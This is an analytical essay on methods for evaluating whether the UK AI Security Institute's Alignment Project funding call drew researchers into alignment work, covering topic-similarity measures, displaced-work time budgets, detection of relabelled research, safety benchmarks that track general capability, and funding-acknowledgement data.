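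Matching people within disciplines would remove this error. The evaluator could also repeat the analysis with an invented call on another growing subject in AI that the funder never offered to fund. If applicants also appear to have moved towards that subject, the method is probably measuring something other than the effect of the call.

Some people who did not apply to the Alignment Project will have won alignment money elsewhere, and some will have changed direction after reading the call or talking to an applicant. Both make applicants and non-applicants more alike and the estimate smaller. The money from elsewhere doesn't bias an estimate of what this one call added in a field with many funders, but it would make the result a poor guide to what all the calls had achieved together.

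Changes in vocabulary are harder to deal with. If everyone starts calling the same work "scalable oversight", the year effect removes most of the change. But applicants have just spent weeks with the funder's description, so they are more likely than others to borrow its terms, even when their research stays the same.

Publication times vary by discipline. A machine-learning team can post a paper online within months of starting, while a mathematician or an economist may take years. An early study would therefore understate movement among the outsiders the Alignment Project hoped to attract. The Swedish effect took about three years to level off, so if a call that opened in July 2025 followed the same pattern, a study would need to wait until the middle of 2028.

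Mancuso and Broström also smoothed each person's similarity over three years, from the year before to the year after. This steadies the scores of people who publish little, but it blurs the timing, because a paper from the year after the call counts towards the score for the year of the call. For quick results, an alignment study would do better to use the date each paper first appeared online and leave the scores unsmoothed.

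Some alignment research never becomes a paper. Forum posts were the most common type of publication in MATS's survey of its alumni, and Scopus, the database of journals and conferences that Mancuso and Broström used, would miss most of them. People who join AI companies may also stop publishing. When a person had no score for a year, Mancuso and Broström used their score from the nearest year that had one, which accounted for about 14% of all yearly scores. This is sensible for a temporary absence such as parental leave, but if a physicist stopped publishing to work on alignment at a frontier lab, it would record several more years of physics. An evaluator would need to check where people work as well as what they publish.

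AI-assisted writing makes the number of papers a worse measure of research, because a researcher can turn the same amount of work into more papers. A general rise in output would cancel out if applicants and non-applicants used AI equally. But applicants who win grants may use it more, since a grant can pay for AI tools, and they might then publish more papers without doing more research. Average similarity is less affected than a paper count, but a researcher who splits one alignment project into four thin papers will still raise her average. One remedy is to ask every researcher in the study to name her two or three most important pieces of work from each year, published or not, and measure the similarity of only those.

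## Where the researchers came from and what work they gave up

Topic similarity can show that a researcher has moved towards a call's subject, but not what work she gave up to do so. If a grant pays for 24 months of alignment research, an evaluator can identify the displaced work only by tracing whether those months came from another topic, another employer or somebody's spare time.

### Where the time can come from

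| What the person would otherwise be doing | Gain for alignment | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Other machine-learning research | Every month that moves | Work on, say, image recognition or faster training |
| Research in another discipline | Every month that moves, less the time spent learning the subject | Work in economics, physics and so on |
| A doctorate on another subject | Several years of a new researcher's time | The other thesis |
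| A job in industry | Every month that moves, unless the job was already in safety research | Work for the company |
| Another alignment project | None, unless the new project is better or the old one replaces her | The earlier alignment project |
| Nothing, or unpaid alignment work | Only the extra hours | Leisure or other paid work |

If a researcher leaves one alignment project for another and the first project replaces her, the work given up is whatever her replacement was doing before. Unpaid researchers are harder to classify. A person who does alignment research in the evenings may work the same hours after winning a grant, so the grant only improves her finances. If the grant lets her leave an unrelated job, most of the research hours she gains are new to alignment.

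A funder may not regret all the work that researchers gave up. For example, a funder that thinks AI is advancing too fast might be glad if an engineer stopped making models more capable.

### The price of changing a scientist's direction

Nobody appears to have measured how much money it takes to pull researchers into alignment. The best estimate comes from biomedicine, where Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded to targeted calls from the NIH. Scientists can also propose their own ideas in the NIH's open competitions, so they don't have to change direction to apply for its money.

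Myers first measured how close each scientist's earlier papers were to each call, using the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, an online index of biomedical papers:

Similarity(a, b) = Σ wⱼ,ₐ × wⱼ,b, where wⱼ,ₓ = λⱼ,ₓ × √(1/fⱼ)

Here wⱼ,ₓ is the weight of topic j in document x. The weight rises with the number of times the document uses the topic (through λ) and falls with how common the topic is in general (f). A call and a paper that both repeatedly mention a rare virus therefore score higher than a pair that repeatedly mentions cells.

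The next step was to pair some 140,000 potential applicants with the calls, which gave 20.2 million pairs. Scientists applied in only 5.47 of every 10,000 pairs, or about 11,000 times in all. Myers then estimated what made an application more likely:

Chance of applying = effect of similarity + effect of money + effect of expected rivals + other features + e

No record exists of how many rivals a scientist expected. Myers estimated the number for each call by predicting every scientist's chance of applying from similarity, money and the call's other features, then adding up those chances.

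The ratio of the effects of money and similarity gives the rate at which scientists trade money against closeness to their own work. In the versions that allow for rivals and measure both in standard deviations, similarity had three to six times the effect of money. Its effect was concentrated among the scientists whose work was closest to the call. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

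To put a price on this, an evaluator needs to know how far applicants move from their earlier work, and the wording of a call is only a rough guide. Myers used the proposals scientists submitted to estimate how much a scientist would have to change her research to answer a call, given how similar her earlier work was to it. The NIH would have to offer about four times as much money in expectation (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to get a scientist to propose a project one standard deviation further from her earlier work.

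One standard deviation is not a large change. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Its typical next project, and the projects one standard deviation on either side of it, would all still be research on viruses. They would be something like a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and a new method of tracking genetic changes in viruses.

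Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction by comparing targeted grants with open ones. If scientists can choose freely between the two, they should keep entering targeted calls until the extra money they expect only just compensates them for changing direction. Winners of targeted grants received about 9% more in the first year than winners of open grants in the same research area and period, and about 22% more when the comparison was between grants to the same scientist. This reasoning fails if scientists like or dislike targeted calls for some other reason, because the extra money then reflects that preference too.

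The Alignment Project's £27m, shared among 800 applications, gives each an expected £34,000. If Myers's price applied, attracting researchers whose work is one standard deviation further from the call's topic would require an expected £135,000 each, or a £108m fund for the same number of applicants.

The true price for alignment is probably lower. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas much alignment research needs only computers, and the Alignment Project offered computing power as well as money. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funded, so some of the price may reflect scientists' dislike of neglected subjects. That could apply to alignment too, since the UK AI Security Institute deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates", according to its *The Alignment Project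 by UK AISI*. But alignment as a whole has become popular, and some researchers would have moved towards it without extra funding.

This high price helps explain why most applicants to targeted NIH calls had already worked on the topic, and these applicants give up little other research. For everyone else, money may not be the main barrier. Myers cites research showing that after a scientist died prematurely, people from neighbouring fields moved into that scientist's field. The death had removed a competitor or gatekeeper, and no funder had paid them to move.

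Myers found that the extra cost of the NIH's targeted calls "may be more than offset by more productive scientists pursuing these grants". Before applying, applicants to targeted and open calls had published about equally, averaging 17.3 and 17.5 papers respectively as first or last author. Afterwards the targeted applicants published more, averaging 10.3 papers against 9.0, though these simple averages combine applicants who won grants with those who didn't. Attracting productive applicants benefits an alignment funder more than it benefits science as a whole, because those researchers would also have done more on the topics they left.

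### What moving costs the researcher

Researchers have good reasons to ask for a lot in return for changing fields. In *Nature*, Hill and co-authors described a "pivot penalty", in which scientists' new papers have less impact the further they move from their past work. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study's evidence as supporting the explanation that people leave their expertise, reputation and contacts behind in the old field. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an evaluator of the working paper praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting were under-explored, and suggested other explanations for the penalty, including changes in what journals prefer.

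*Become a better you* (2021) appears to find the opposite. It compared scientists' later papers with their earlier ones and found that those who had changed direction most had the largest increase in citations per paper. Both results could be true. Scientists whose early papers attracted little notice have more reason to leave their field and more room to improve, but their new papers may still be cited less than those of people who had always worked in the new field. The comparison also excludes anyone who changed direction and then stopped publishing, because they have no later papers to count.

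If alignment has a pivot penalty, a month that moves from economics to alignment costs economics more than alignment gains, at least at first.

Researchers who change fields as early as the start of a doctorate are still at a disadvantage. Xiang and colleagues analysed 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant was trying to pivot to a different field from that of their last degree. Among applicants with similar records, the average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Once enrolled, the average pivoter was 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time than a student who had stayed in the same field, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 19%. Pivoters had no compensating advantage in publications or citations, even among the most successful students.

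These penalties are modest compared with Myers's fourfold price, although the two measure different things. They suggest that bringing students into the field costs less than bringing in professors. But new students cannot supervise anyone for years, so recruiting them does not ease the shortage of mentors.

Money and career prospects also don't explain every change of direction. Gautheron (2023) studied how physicists moved between topics and found that the effort of learning a new area influenced which topics they moved to. Physicists with diverse connections tended to change more, while those with more power in their field kept steadier research agendas. A funding call that recruits eminent researchers may therefore recruit those least inclined to change topics.

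Researchers also change direction because of chance or their employers. Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* draws on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers about how their work changed between winning a grant and publishing the results. Almost all mentioned serendipity, and several described institutions redeploying malaria researchers to work on COVID. Interviews with 21 people can't show how common each cause is, but they give evaluators a reason not to treat a researcher's old plan as the counterfactual, since she might have dropped it without any grant.

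### Who won the Alignment Project's grants

UK AISI chose three of its 60 projects to illustrate the programme's range. The project leaders' earlier papers give some evidence of where each project came from, but much less of what work it displaced.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the team is training the checker to have as little agency as possible. Bengio and colleagues described Scientist AI in a February 2025 paper, five months before the call opened, so the call did not bring them into alignment research. We can't tell from the paper whether LawZero would have paid for this part of the work from other funds, or what its project staff would be doing instead.

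The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design and information design, which study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, to AI alignment. Part of their project is about what an AI system should remember and what its developers should make it forget. They have written together in these fields for about twenty years, and alignment is a new application of their expertise. Bergemann had already co-written a paper on the pricing of language models in early 2025, so the change may not be sudden. We can't tell from their publications which economics papers they would otherwise have written in the next two years, and a gap in their output might not show up until after the grant ends.

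Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca published the method, Energy Conserving Descent, in 2022, before the call. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the new project will test whether that can help steer training towards safer models. Without the grant, the team might have spent the same months improving the method for general use, in which case the grant displaced little except a different set of experiments. Alternatively, Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, might have gone back to physics, and the grant would have displaced that work.

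Announcements from the winners' institutions describe seven more projects. The table sorts all ten by the field their leaders came from.

| Background | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| An existing AI safety group | LawZero; Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | 2 |
| Economics or physics | Bergemann and Morris; Silverstein and Ganguli; Kahn | 3 |
| Statistics, engineering or machine learning | Duchi, Van Roy and Johari; Van Roy; Jin; Kong; Jiang | 5 |

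Four of these projects are Canadian. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that each receives $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. Yonatan Kahn will use simulated particle-physics data to test how AI models learn, and Bei Jiang will estimate the risk of failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Jiang works, describes the tools for estimating that risk as well established in other fields but underused in AI. Two more projects come from Stanford. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one as a mathematical model of how training produces a misaligned system, and the other as a study of what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

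The table fits UK AISI's aim of attracting other disciplines, but it is weak evidence that the call succeeded. A background in statistics or machine learning doesn't rule out earlier work on alignment. The ten are also not a random sample, since the funder picked three for their variety and the others' institutions publicised their awards. Even in a random sample, finding two out of ten from established safety groups would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 3% to 56%.

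A proper classification would cover every project. The evaluator would collect each project leader's papers that appeared before 30 July 2025 and ask alignment researchers, without telling them who had won, which papers were about alignment. Leaders with no alignment papers would count as newcomers.

A classification of researchers' backgrounds should cover staff as well as project leaders, because staff often do most of the work. The ELLIS Institute (2026), in Tübingen, says its grant will pay five researchers to work full time for two years, a total of 120 person-months, on whether AI models can detect when they are being tested. All three project leaders already ran AI safety groups, so classifying only the leaders would suggest that the grant brought nobody into the field, even if all five researchers came from other subjects.

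### A time budget for displaced work

An evaluator can measure displaced work directly by drawing up a time budget for everyone on a project. For each person, the evaluator records the months spent on every activity during the grant and estimates the months she would have spent on each without it. Since a two-year grant contains 24 months either way, the two sides must balance:

Months gained by alignment = months lost by everything else

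Suppose a grant would support an economics professor, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student over 24 months. Without the grant, the professor would spend 12 months on auction theory and 12 on teaching, the postdoc would work on another alignment project, and the student would study image recognition. With it, the professor spends 5 months on alignment, 8 on auction theory and 11 on teaching. The postdoc spends all 24 months on the new project, and the student spends 20 on it and 4 finishing a paper about images.

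| Activity | Months without the grant | Months with the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 24 | 49 | +25 |
| Image recognition | 24 | 4 | −20 |
| Auction theory | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Teaching | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Total | 72 | 72 | 0 |

The funder's final report would show 49 months of alignment research, but only 25 of them would be additional. If the postdoc's other project hired a software engineer to replace her for the full two years, alignment would gain all 49 months and the engineer's old employer would lose 24. The evaluator therefore has to find out who filled the vacancy, if anyone, and where they came from, as well as tracking the researcher who left.

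The column for how researchers would have spent their time without the grant is the hardest to fill in. Applicants can state their plans before they know the result, but plans change, as Coburn's interviewees found. Time budgets from similar applicants who were turned down are better evidence, because they include the changes of plan that happen to everyone. People hired after the award never applied for the grant, so when they start, the evaluator should ask what other jobs or doctoral places they could have taken.

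Applying for funding also takes time, and unsuccessful applicants spend most of that time. If one person from each of the Alignment Project's 101 finalists worked half-time on the full proposal for four weeks, that stage alone used almost four years of research time. Some of that time may have helped the applicants' later work, but all of it was taken from other activities.

Some of the months a grant pays for may go to learning the field rather than to useful research. If the professor needs 3 of her 5 months to learn the subject, alignment has gained 2 months of her research by the end of the grant, while auction theory has lost 4. Whether the 3 months of learning were worthwhile depends on how long she keeps working on alignment.

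## Telling new alignment research from relabelled machine learning

A time budget works only if someone can decide which months count as alignment research. A researcher's own description is unreliable, because she may have relabelled work that was already under way.

A group of researchers has relabelled its work if its descriptions of the work have changed more than the work itself. The topic-similarity scores in the Swedish study can't separate a change in description from a change in the work, because they come from titles and abstracts, which a researcher would rewrite to please a funder. Nobody appears to have measured relabelling after an alignment call. The evidence below on how funding affects wording comes from economics, nanotechnology and American federal grants, while the evidence on benchmarks and the size of the field comes from AI safety.

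### Scoring words and content separately

An evaluator can score each paper twice. One score records whether the abstract uses the call's vocabulary, such as "scalable oversight". The other records whether the research is on the call's topic, in the opinion of a judge who can't see that vocabulary. Let V be the share of papers that use the vocabulary and C the share with on-topic content, with 0 for the years before the call and 1 for the years after:

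Relabelling = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here is an invented example for the papers of everyone who applied to a call.

| Applicants' papers | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vocabulary, on topic | 10% | 22% | +12 |
| Use the vocabulary, off topic | 10% | 22% | +12 |
| Don't use the vocabulary, on topic | 8% | 4% | −4 |
| Don't use the vocabulary, off topic | 72% | 52% | −20 |

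V rises by 24 points, from 20% to 44%, while C rises by 8 points, from 18% to 26%. The 16-point difference is relabelling, so an evaluator who trusted the abstracts would report three times the real increase.

The 16 points are the sum of two changes in the table. Off-topic papers that use the vocabulary rose by 12 points, and a funder should worry about those. On-topic papers that don't use it fell by 4 points, which is much less of a problem because it probably means that some alignment research that had gone by other names now uses the standard one.

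As with topic similarity, the evaluator has to subtract the change among non-applicants. If their vocabulary score rose by 8 points and their content score by 5, their relabelling was 3 points. Subtracting that from the applicants' 16 points leaves 13 that applying might explain.

### Judging content with the words hidden

An evaluator with thousands of papers needs a language model to do most of the judging and people to check it.

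1. Fix the vocabulary before looking at any results, by listing the phrases that are much more common in the call than in earlier machine-learning papers.
2. Remove those phrases from each paper, along with the title, authors, date and acknowledgements. The methods and experiments are better material than the abstract, because a researcher can't easily rewrite them to suit a funder.
3. Ask the model about each paper separately, giving it a written definition of alignment research and asking whether the remaining text meets it.
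4. Ask at least two alignment researchers to judge a random sample of the same texts, without telling them who applied, who won or what the model answered.
5. Use their judgements to estimate the model's error rates, and correct the result.

The human judges must not know which papers an alignment fund paid for, because they will be inclined to read those papers as alignment. Removing the call's vocabulary may not be enough to hide this. The evaluator can check by asking the judges to guess whether each paper came before or after the call. If they do better than chance, some clue to the date remains, though it may only be the name of a recent AI model. The evaluator should also test the language model by rewriting some old abstracts in the call's terms without changing their content, stripping out the vocabulary as before, and checking that the model gives the same answers as it did for the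 originals.

Errors in judging content make relabelling look larger than it is. If the model recognises a share s of on-topic papers and wrongly accepts a share f of the others, then

Measured rise in C = (s − f) × true rise in C

With s at 80% and f at 5%, the measured rise of 8 points in the example would correspond to a true rise of 8/0.75 = 10.7 points. Relabelling among applicants would then be 13.3 points instead of 16. Counting words involves almost no error, so an evaluator who skips this correction understates only the rise in new research and will find relabelling even where there is none. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same before and after the call, so the human judges need papers from both periods.

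### Economists and the flagged words

The most detailed attempt to separate changes in wording from changes in topic examines a case where researchers had reason to avoid certain terms rather than adopt them. Early in 2025, US agencies began screening research grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, studied whether economists changed their papers in response. The agencies had not strictly banned the words, and the screening did not cover economists' working papers.

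Rohner and colleagues collected 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post working papers before journal review, so the posting dates are close to when they wrote them. Of the 15,022 papers classed as American, about half came from teams based mostly at universities that rely heavily on federal research money. If the screening mattered, those teams had more reason to react.

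1. Search the abstracts for 197 flagged terms and their spelling variants.
2. Ask a language model how each abstract uses each term, since "equity" can mean company shares and "race" can mean a contest. Keep the uses that concern gender, race or the environment.
3. Compare how the share of papers with such a term changed at the more and less dependent universities.
4. Ask the model, in a separate query, whether each of those papers has a core research question about gender, race or the environment.
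5. Ask it about all 28,081 abstracts, without mentioning the list, whether they discuss any of these topics.

After the screening began, the share of papers with flagged content fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others (p = 0.052). About 12% of those universities' papers had such content over the whole period, so the fall was roughly a fifth. A simpler before-and-after comparison gave 2.7 points (p = 0.025). Flagged words in any context showed no such fall, so a plain word count would have missed the effect. The evidence is only moderately strong. When Rohner and colleagues followed individual economists and classed them by their own university, the fall was 1.2 points and not statistically significant.

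Of the 2.7 points, 1.5 came from papers whose core question was about gender, race or the environment, and 1.2 came from papers that mentioned these topics in passing. Neither part was significant on its own. A paper with the same question but no flagged words left in its abstract would also have dropped out of the count, so the split doesn't show that economists gave up those questions.

The fifth step can detect such a paper, and the results for the environment suggest that some economists dropped the flagged words but kept the topic. Use of flagged environmental words fell by 1.0 point (p = 0.061), while the share of papers discussing the environment stayed about the same. By the formula above, relabelling was about −1 point. When Rohner and colleagues added a longer official list that included "climate change" and "net zero", the fall in environmental words shrank to 0.5 points, as it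 would if authors had switched to related terms. These results are tentative because only 44 papers from the more dependent universities used a flagged environmental word after the screening began.

The method couldn't separate word choice from topic in papers on gender and race. Before 2025, 85% of these papers used a flagged word, compared with 25% of papers on the environment. An economist can hardly write about the gender pay gap without saying "gender" or "women", but can easily avoid "pollution" in a paper on air quality.

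### What carries over to alignment calls

An alignment study could copy most of this design. Many machine-learning researchers post preprints, so the dates would be reliable. The evaluator could also ask about words and topics in separate queries, as Rohner and colleagues did, and check the answers against labels chosen by each paper's authors. Economists give their papers standard subject codes, and Rohner and colleagues' topic query identified 92% of the papers coded as gender economics and 90% of those coded as environmental. Machine-learning conferences ask authors to choose a subject area, but an author who wants to look like an alignment researcher can choose alignment.

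Unlike Rohner and colleagues, the evaluator has to hide the flagged words in the abstracts before asking the model about topics. Leaving them in did little harm in the earlier study because its concern was authors removing words. After an alignment call, the concern is that authors have added words that could lead the model to classify an ordinary paper as alignment research.

The contrast between gender and the environment also helps in choosing terms. If a term like "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, becomes more common, research on the subject has probably grown too, because the term describes the subject so closely. "AI safety" is a better test of relabelling, because researchers can do the same work with or without using the term.

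Sample size may be the main obstacle. The standard error of the 2.7-point estimate was about 1.2 points, so even with 15,022 papers, an effect had to be about 3.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 3,000 papers, it would have to be about 7.5 points. Applicants to an alignment call might well change their wording by that much, since they have a more direct reason to do so than economists whose papers the government wasn't screening.

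### How large the field is depends on the definition

Judging papers by their content requires a definition of alignment research, and recent attempts to count papers in the wider field of AI safety show how much the results depend on that definition. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to check whether each matching paper was mainly about either subject.

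| Definition | Papers |
|---|---|
| Contains any safety or ethics keyword | 11,831 |
| The model also accepts it | 6,442 |
| The model accepts it, and it has a safety keyword | 3,483 |
| The model accepts it, and it has safety keywords only | 2,874 |

The safety keywords included "validation", "testing" and "interpretability", which are common in ordinary machine-learning papers. On 225 papers Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, these keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%. The false-positive rate for machine learning as a whole must be much lower, since only 12% of the full collection matched any keyword from either list. Ethics papers that use safety terms may explain much of the difference.

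In the second filter, the model kept 98% of the keyword matches from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but only 35% of those from the language-processing conferences. If the model was right, keyword counts overstate the amount of safety research far more in language processing than in machine learning.

Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. Their agreement with each other scored 0.925 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and they agreed with the model about as well. This shows that the people and the model could apply the definition consistently, but not that they could detect relabelling, because all three read the same wording and it could have misled them in the same way.

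In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) relied more on who had written a paper. They added papers and preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers to an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work, and ended up with 1,780 safety papers. Including preprints makes sense in a field that publishes so much outside journals. But a collection that starts from well-known safety groups will tend to miss the newcomers many calls hope to attract. An evaluator should still copy how they sorted papers by the risks they addressed. The annotator saw only titles and abstracts, in random order, with the list of categories shuffled each time.

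Whether a researcher appears to have moved into alignment can depend on the definition of alignment research. Suppose she used to make image classifiers robust to blurred photos and now works on stopping chatbots from helping with crimes. She was doing alignment research all along if the definition includes all robustness research, but she is new to the field under a narrower one. An evaluator should fix both definitions in advance and report the results under each.

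### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

Even research that is clearly about safety may add little if larger models would have solved the problem anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. They tested how vulnerable common safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) were to this.

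They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's score on it was its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking correlated with the capability ranking. The table gives some of the results, with scores arranged so that higher always means safer.

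| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising stronger models | 78% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

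For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. They named grant applications as one cause of safetywashing, because researchers have an incentive to describe their work as safety research to appeal to funders. This explanation is plausible, but they had no data on grants.

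A high correlation across models doesn't settle whether a project is safety research. If a new training method makes a model more truthful without making it generally more capable, it has improved safety, even though larger models are also more truthful. For a funded project, the evaluator should compare the same model with and without the method, on both safety and general benchmarks. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would follow such a rule, since researchers have ignored similar ones before, but a funder can make it a condition of the grant.

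Later studies have also shown that the correlations are unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, models classify records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at 0.16, down from 0.85 when the study covered only nine models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will misuse dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety.

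The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to which topics count as safety now, especially since today's models are far more capable than the 26 that Ren and colleagues tested. Some of the labels have also changed. Ren and colleagues classed GPQA as a benchmark for research on overseeing AI, but Wang and colleagues used it to measure general knowledge. Ren and colleagues classed Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, as a measure of alignment, but *PropensityBench* used Arena's ratings to measure general ability.

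### What happened with nanotechnology

Nanotechnology shows what can happen when funders put a lot of money behind a new label. In 2003, with $2.4bn earmarked for an American nanotechnology programme, Eric Drexler complained: "Work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology." Drexler was not a neutral observer, because he had popularised the word in the 1980s to mean building tiny machines atom by atom, and hardly any of the money was going to that. But Military.com's *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* also quotes Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to the subject and thought that scientists were using the name to dress up small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science.

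Nanotechnology scientists made similar admissions. A writer in Slate (2016) recalled a colleague calling it "a 14-letter fast-track to funding", and knew scientists who would say in private that it was a convenient name for what they had done for years. According to The Conversation's *The BS and the science of nanotechnology*, most experts realised at the time that the pitch was more marketing than science, but went along with it for the promised funding.

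These statements are good evidence that relabelling happened, since the people making them had little to gain by admitting it. They don't show how common it was, because scientists whose work really had changed had nothing to admit, and a journalist would have had less reason to quote them.

### In defence of relabelling

The nanotechnology label may also have changed the research. Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a post on a nanoscientist's blog, discusses what would happen if the funding dried up. The blogger concluded that two changes would last, because researchers had got used to working across disciplines and had become more interested in making working devices than in testing theories. He had first thought that scientists would relabel their work again and carry on as before. The Conversation's article likewise credits the field with inspiring a new generation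 of scientists and engineers.

Alignment could benefit in the same way. An interpretability specialist who starts calling her work alignment may reach readers who want to know whether a model is hiding something, and their questions may change her next project. If so, alignment content would increase a few years after alignment vocabulary does. An evaluator who measured relabelling only in the first year would mistake the start of a real change for mere relabelling, so the measurement needs repeating in later years.

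Another defence is that the work was always relevant to alignment and only lacked the name. In the invented example, such work accounts for the 4-point fall among on-topic papers that didn't use the vocabulary. The defence is reasonable for much of interpretability, but for robustness it depends on the kind of robustness studied. Ren and colleagues found that scores on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers find hard, correlated 98% with ordinary accuracy. For images that an attacker had deliberately altered, the correlation was −42%. A researcher who worked on deliberate attacks therefore has a much better case that her research was always about safety than one who worked on hard photographs.

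Relevant work isn't necessarily additional, though. If the project would have gone ahead anyway, the funder can claim credit only for what the relabelling led to later, such as a follow-up that the interpretability specialist would not otherwise have thought of.

### Proposals written with AI

AI has made it much easier to write a proposal that resembles what a funder has supported before. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied about 5,700 confidential proposals from two American universities to the NSF and the NIH, and about 131,000 awards from the same agencies. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written or edited, then measured how much each abstract differed from everything the agency had funded the year before.

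Qian and colleagues compared projects by the same researcher and found that those written with more use of AI were closer to recently funded work. Going from light to heavy use (the 25th to the 75th percentile) lowered an award's distinctiveness rank by about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. Heavy use was also associated with a chance of success about four percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no detectable difference at the NSF.

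The shift seems to involve more than style. When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts' average distinctiveness hardly changed. The ideas may therefore have become more conventional, although researchers may just use AI more for their safer projects. But a general rewrite is a weak test of relabelling, because an applicant can give the model the text of the call and ask it to make an existing project fit.

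Proposals with more AI-written text were also no less similar to the same researcher's earlier proposals. Researchers had moved closer to what the agency funds without moving away from their earlier work. Relabelling would produce this pattern, but so would researchers choosing the existing ideas that the agency is most likely to fund.

In 2015, an applicant who used the field's terms correctly had probably read some of its papers. Correct terminology is now much weaker evidence of this, because a language model can write the Alignment Project's short first-stage statements in minutes. UK AISI could still compare those statements with the past work that applicants submitted. An evaluator could remove the call's vocabulary from both and ask blind judges whether each statement describes a new project or the next step in an old one.

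## Tracing papers to funders through acknowledgements

To judge whether a call's papers are new or relabelled, an evaluator must first know which papers the call paid for. Researchers usually name their funders in a short statement near the end of a paper, and databases collect millions of these statements. The accuracy figures below come from science in general, and the largest count of papers by funder comes from AI research as a whole. Only the worked example and the bibliographies concern alignment or AI safety.

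### From a thank-you to a funder

The evaluator collects the papers, extracts the funding statement from each, matches the names and grant numbers to real funders and grants, and divides the credit when a paper has several funders.

Matching funder names is the hardest step, because authors write the same name in many ways. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, started with 7.4 million different funder names from Web of Science, a large database of research papers. They grouped nearly identical names and looked up each group in a register of organisations, trying exact names first, then names contained in longer ones, then acronyms. They checked the most common unmatched names by hand. They matched 1.9 million names, which made up 72% of all mentions.

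Most of the unmatched names were rare. Only 0.1% of names with at least 1,000 mentions stayed unmatched, compared with 58% of those with 10 to 100 mentions and 74% of those with fewer. An alignment fund would probably be in one of the lower bands, especially as some funders have changed their names. One grantee may thank Open Philanthropy and another Coefficient Giving for money from the same source.

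Another problem is that an acronym can stand for several organisations. When a name fits more than one, Dalsgaard and colleagues choose one in an author's country, starting with the first author. That rule could misidentify UK AISI, which has grantees in eight countries. If an American grantee thanks "AISI", the rule might assign the paper to the American Iron and Steel Institute.

An evaluator studying one fund can avoid most of this by listing every version of its name and searching the full text of the acknowledgements. *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas, 2016) explains that Web of Science keeps this text along with the funder names and grant numbers extracted from it. The evaluator also needs the grant numbers, because a paper that names only UK AISI could have been funded by the Alignment Project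 or the Challenge Fund.

### How errors change a funder's count

Recall is the share of a paper's real funders that the database lists. Precision is the share of listed funders that are correct. Low recall makes a funder's count too small, while low precision adds papers that somebody else paid for:

Reported count = true count × recall / precision

Dalsgaard and colleagues compared database records with the papers themselves, using 250 papers for Web of Science and 100 each for OpenAlex and Dimensions. The last three columns apply their results to an invented funder with 100 papers.

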